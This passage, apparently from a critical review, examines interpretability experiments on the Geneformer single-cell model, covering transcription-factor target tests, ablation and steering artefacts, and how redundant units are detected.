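The right-hand column combines his co-activation counts with the number of working units in the atlas. The two columns are almost equal, as they would be if the methods were unrelated.

### Three transcription factors out of 48

A transcription factor is a protein that controls the activity of other genes, called its targets. Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer had learned which genes control which, using data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time with a technique called CRISPRi. The experimenters intervened on the network's input by changing real cells before the network received their data.

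He examined 100 suppressed genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets. For each gene, he compared 20 altered cells with a sample of unaltered ones. For 92 genes, at least one unit at layer 11 responded, with an average of 2.54 units per gene. He then used another Fisher's test to check whether the responding units' top genes included unusually many known targets of the suppressed factor. They did for only three of the 48 factors (6.2%), below the 30% he had set as the criterion for success.

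The autoencoder had learned from a single cell line, which might have limited what it could represent. He therefore trained new autoencoders on a mixture of that line and immune, kidney and lung cells. The best layer had target-specific responses for five factors, none of them among the original three. Random draws of three and five factors from the 48 would have no factor in common 71% of the time.

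Even these few successes may be due to chance. The new autoencoders produced 0, 4, 5 and 1 successes at layers 0, 5, 11 and 17, a total of 10 out of 192 tests (5.2%). This is about the rate expected from uncorrected tests at the 5% level if no unit represented regulation. The article does not say whether the tests in this last step were corrected for multiple comparisons.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, because training the autoencoder on broader data hardly helped. He may be right, but the test also had little power, because two or three responding units supply at most about 60 top genes and, as he acknowledges, the database of known targets is incomplete. A different comparison in the companion study supports his conclusion. The study's links predicted with 56.4% accuracy whether suppressing one gene would raise or lower another, compared with about 50% for guessing.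 Kendiukhov interprets this to mean that Geneformer encodes which genes are active together, not which ones control others.

The failure does not invalidate the pathway names. One Geneformer unit is named after a stage of the cell cycle because its top genes, including CDK1 and CDC20, are known to take part in cell division. If the background and the correction were sound, Fisher's test supports the claim that the unit's top genes include more members of the gene set for that stage than expected. It does not show which gene controls which, because the same genes would be at the top whether CDK1 controlled CDC20, CDC20 controlled CDK1 or a third gene controlled both. Likewise, a name such as "targets of SRF" can describe the genes that activate a unit without implying that the unit would respond correctly if someone suppressed SRF.

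### Unnatural activations and steering

Any intervention can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself, and the response may then reveal little about how the network normally works. In the layer 11 ablations, Kendiukhov replaced Geneformer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus the ablated unit. Since the reconstruction explains only 81.6% of the variance, the later layers also lost much of the remaining information. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting only the unit's contribution from the original activations.

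Suppressing a gene in a living cell changes the expression of many other genes as the cell reacts to the loss, so a unit that responds may reflect the cell's general condition rather than the suppressed gene. Kendiukhov interprets most of the responses this way.

Steering a unit can also move a model's output in the opposite direction from the one its association suggests. Kendiukhov selected 14 Geneformer units that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. He multiplied their activations by five in immature cells and measured whether the output moved towards the pattern of mature cells. For nine of the 14, it moved away on average. All three units in the last layer moved it towards the mature pattern in every cell. These effects may have been so consistent because changes in the last layer affect the output without passing through further layers. The average shifts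 were tiny, at most about 0.003 on a cosine scale, and he reports no comparison with steering random units.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* reports that steering selected units closed 11.2% of a gap in the model's predictions, 4.5 times as much as a random baseline. Without the baseline, a reader could not tell how much of the 11.2% was due to choosing the right units.

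### Backup units

Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses. Suppose either of two units is enough for a network to recognise a duck. Ablating one changes nothing because the other is still enough, so the analyst may wrongly conclude that the first has no role. Ablating both would reveal the redundancy, since their joint effect would exceed the sum of their separate effects.

Kendiukhov ablated eight sets of three Geneformer units. In seven of the sets, the three units shared a pathway. Ablating two units together had, on average, about 74% of the summed effects of ablating them separately, and ablating three together had about 59%. Of 5,000 effects on later units, 4,703 were smaller than the sum and seven were larger. He describes this as massive redundancy and concludes that the network has no mechanisms that need several of these units at once.

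The pattern fits the opposite explanation at least as well, that a later unit needs both of two earlier ones. Ablating either would then silence it, and ablating both would do nothing more, so the joint effect would be half the sum of the separate effects. Saturation could also explain the pattern, because an activation that has already reached zero cannot fall further. There is little sign of backups within the eight sets, but other units could still have compensated for all three at once.
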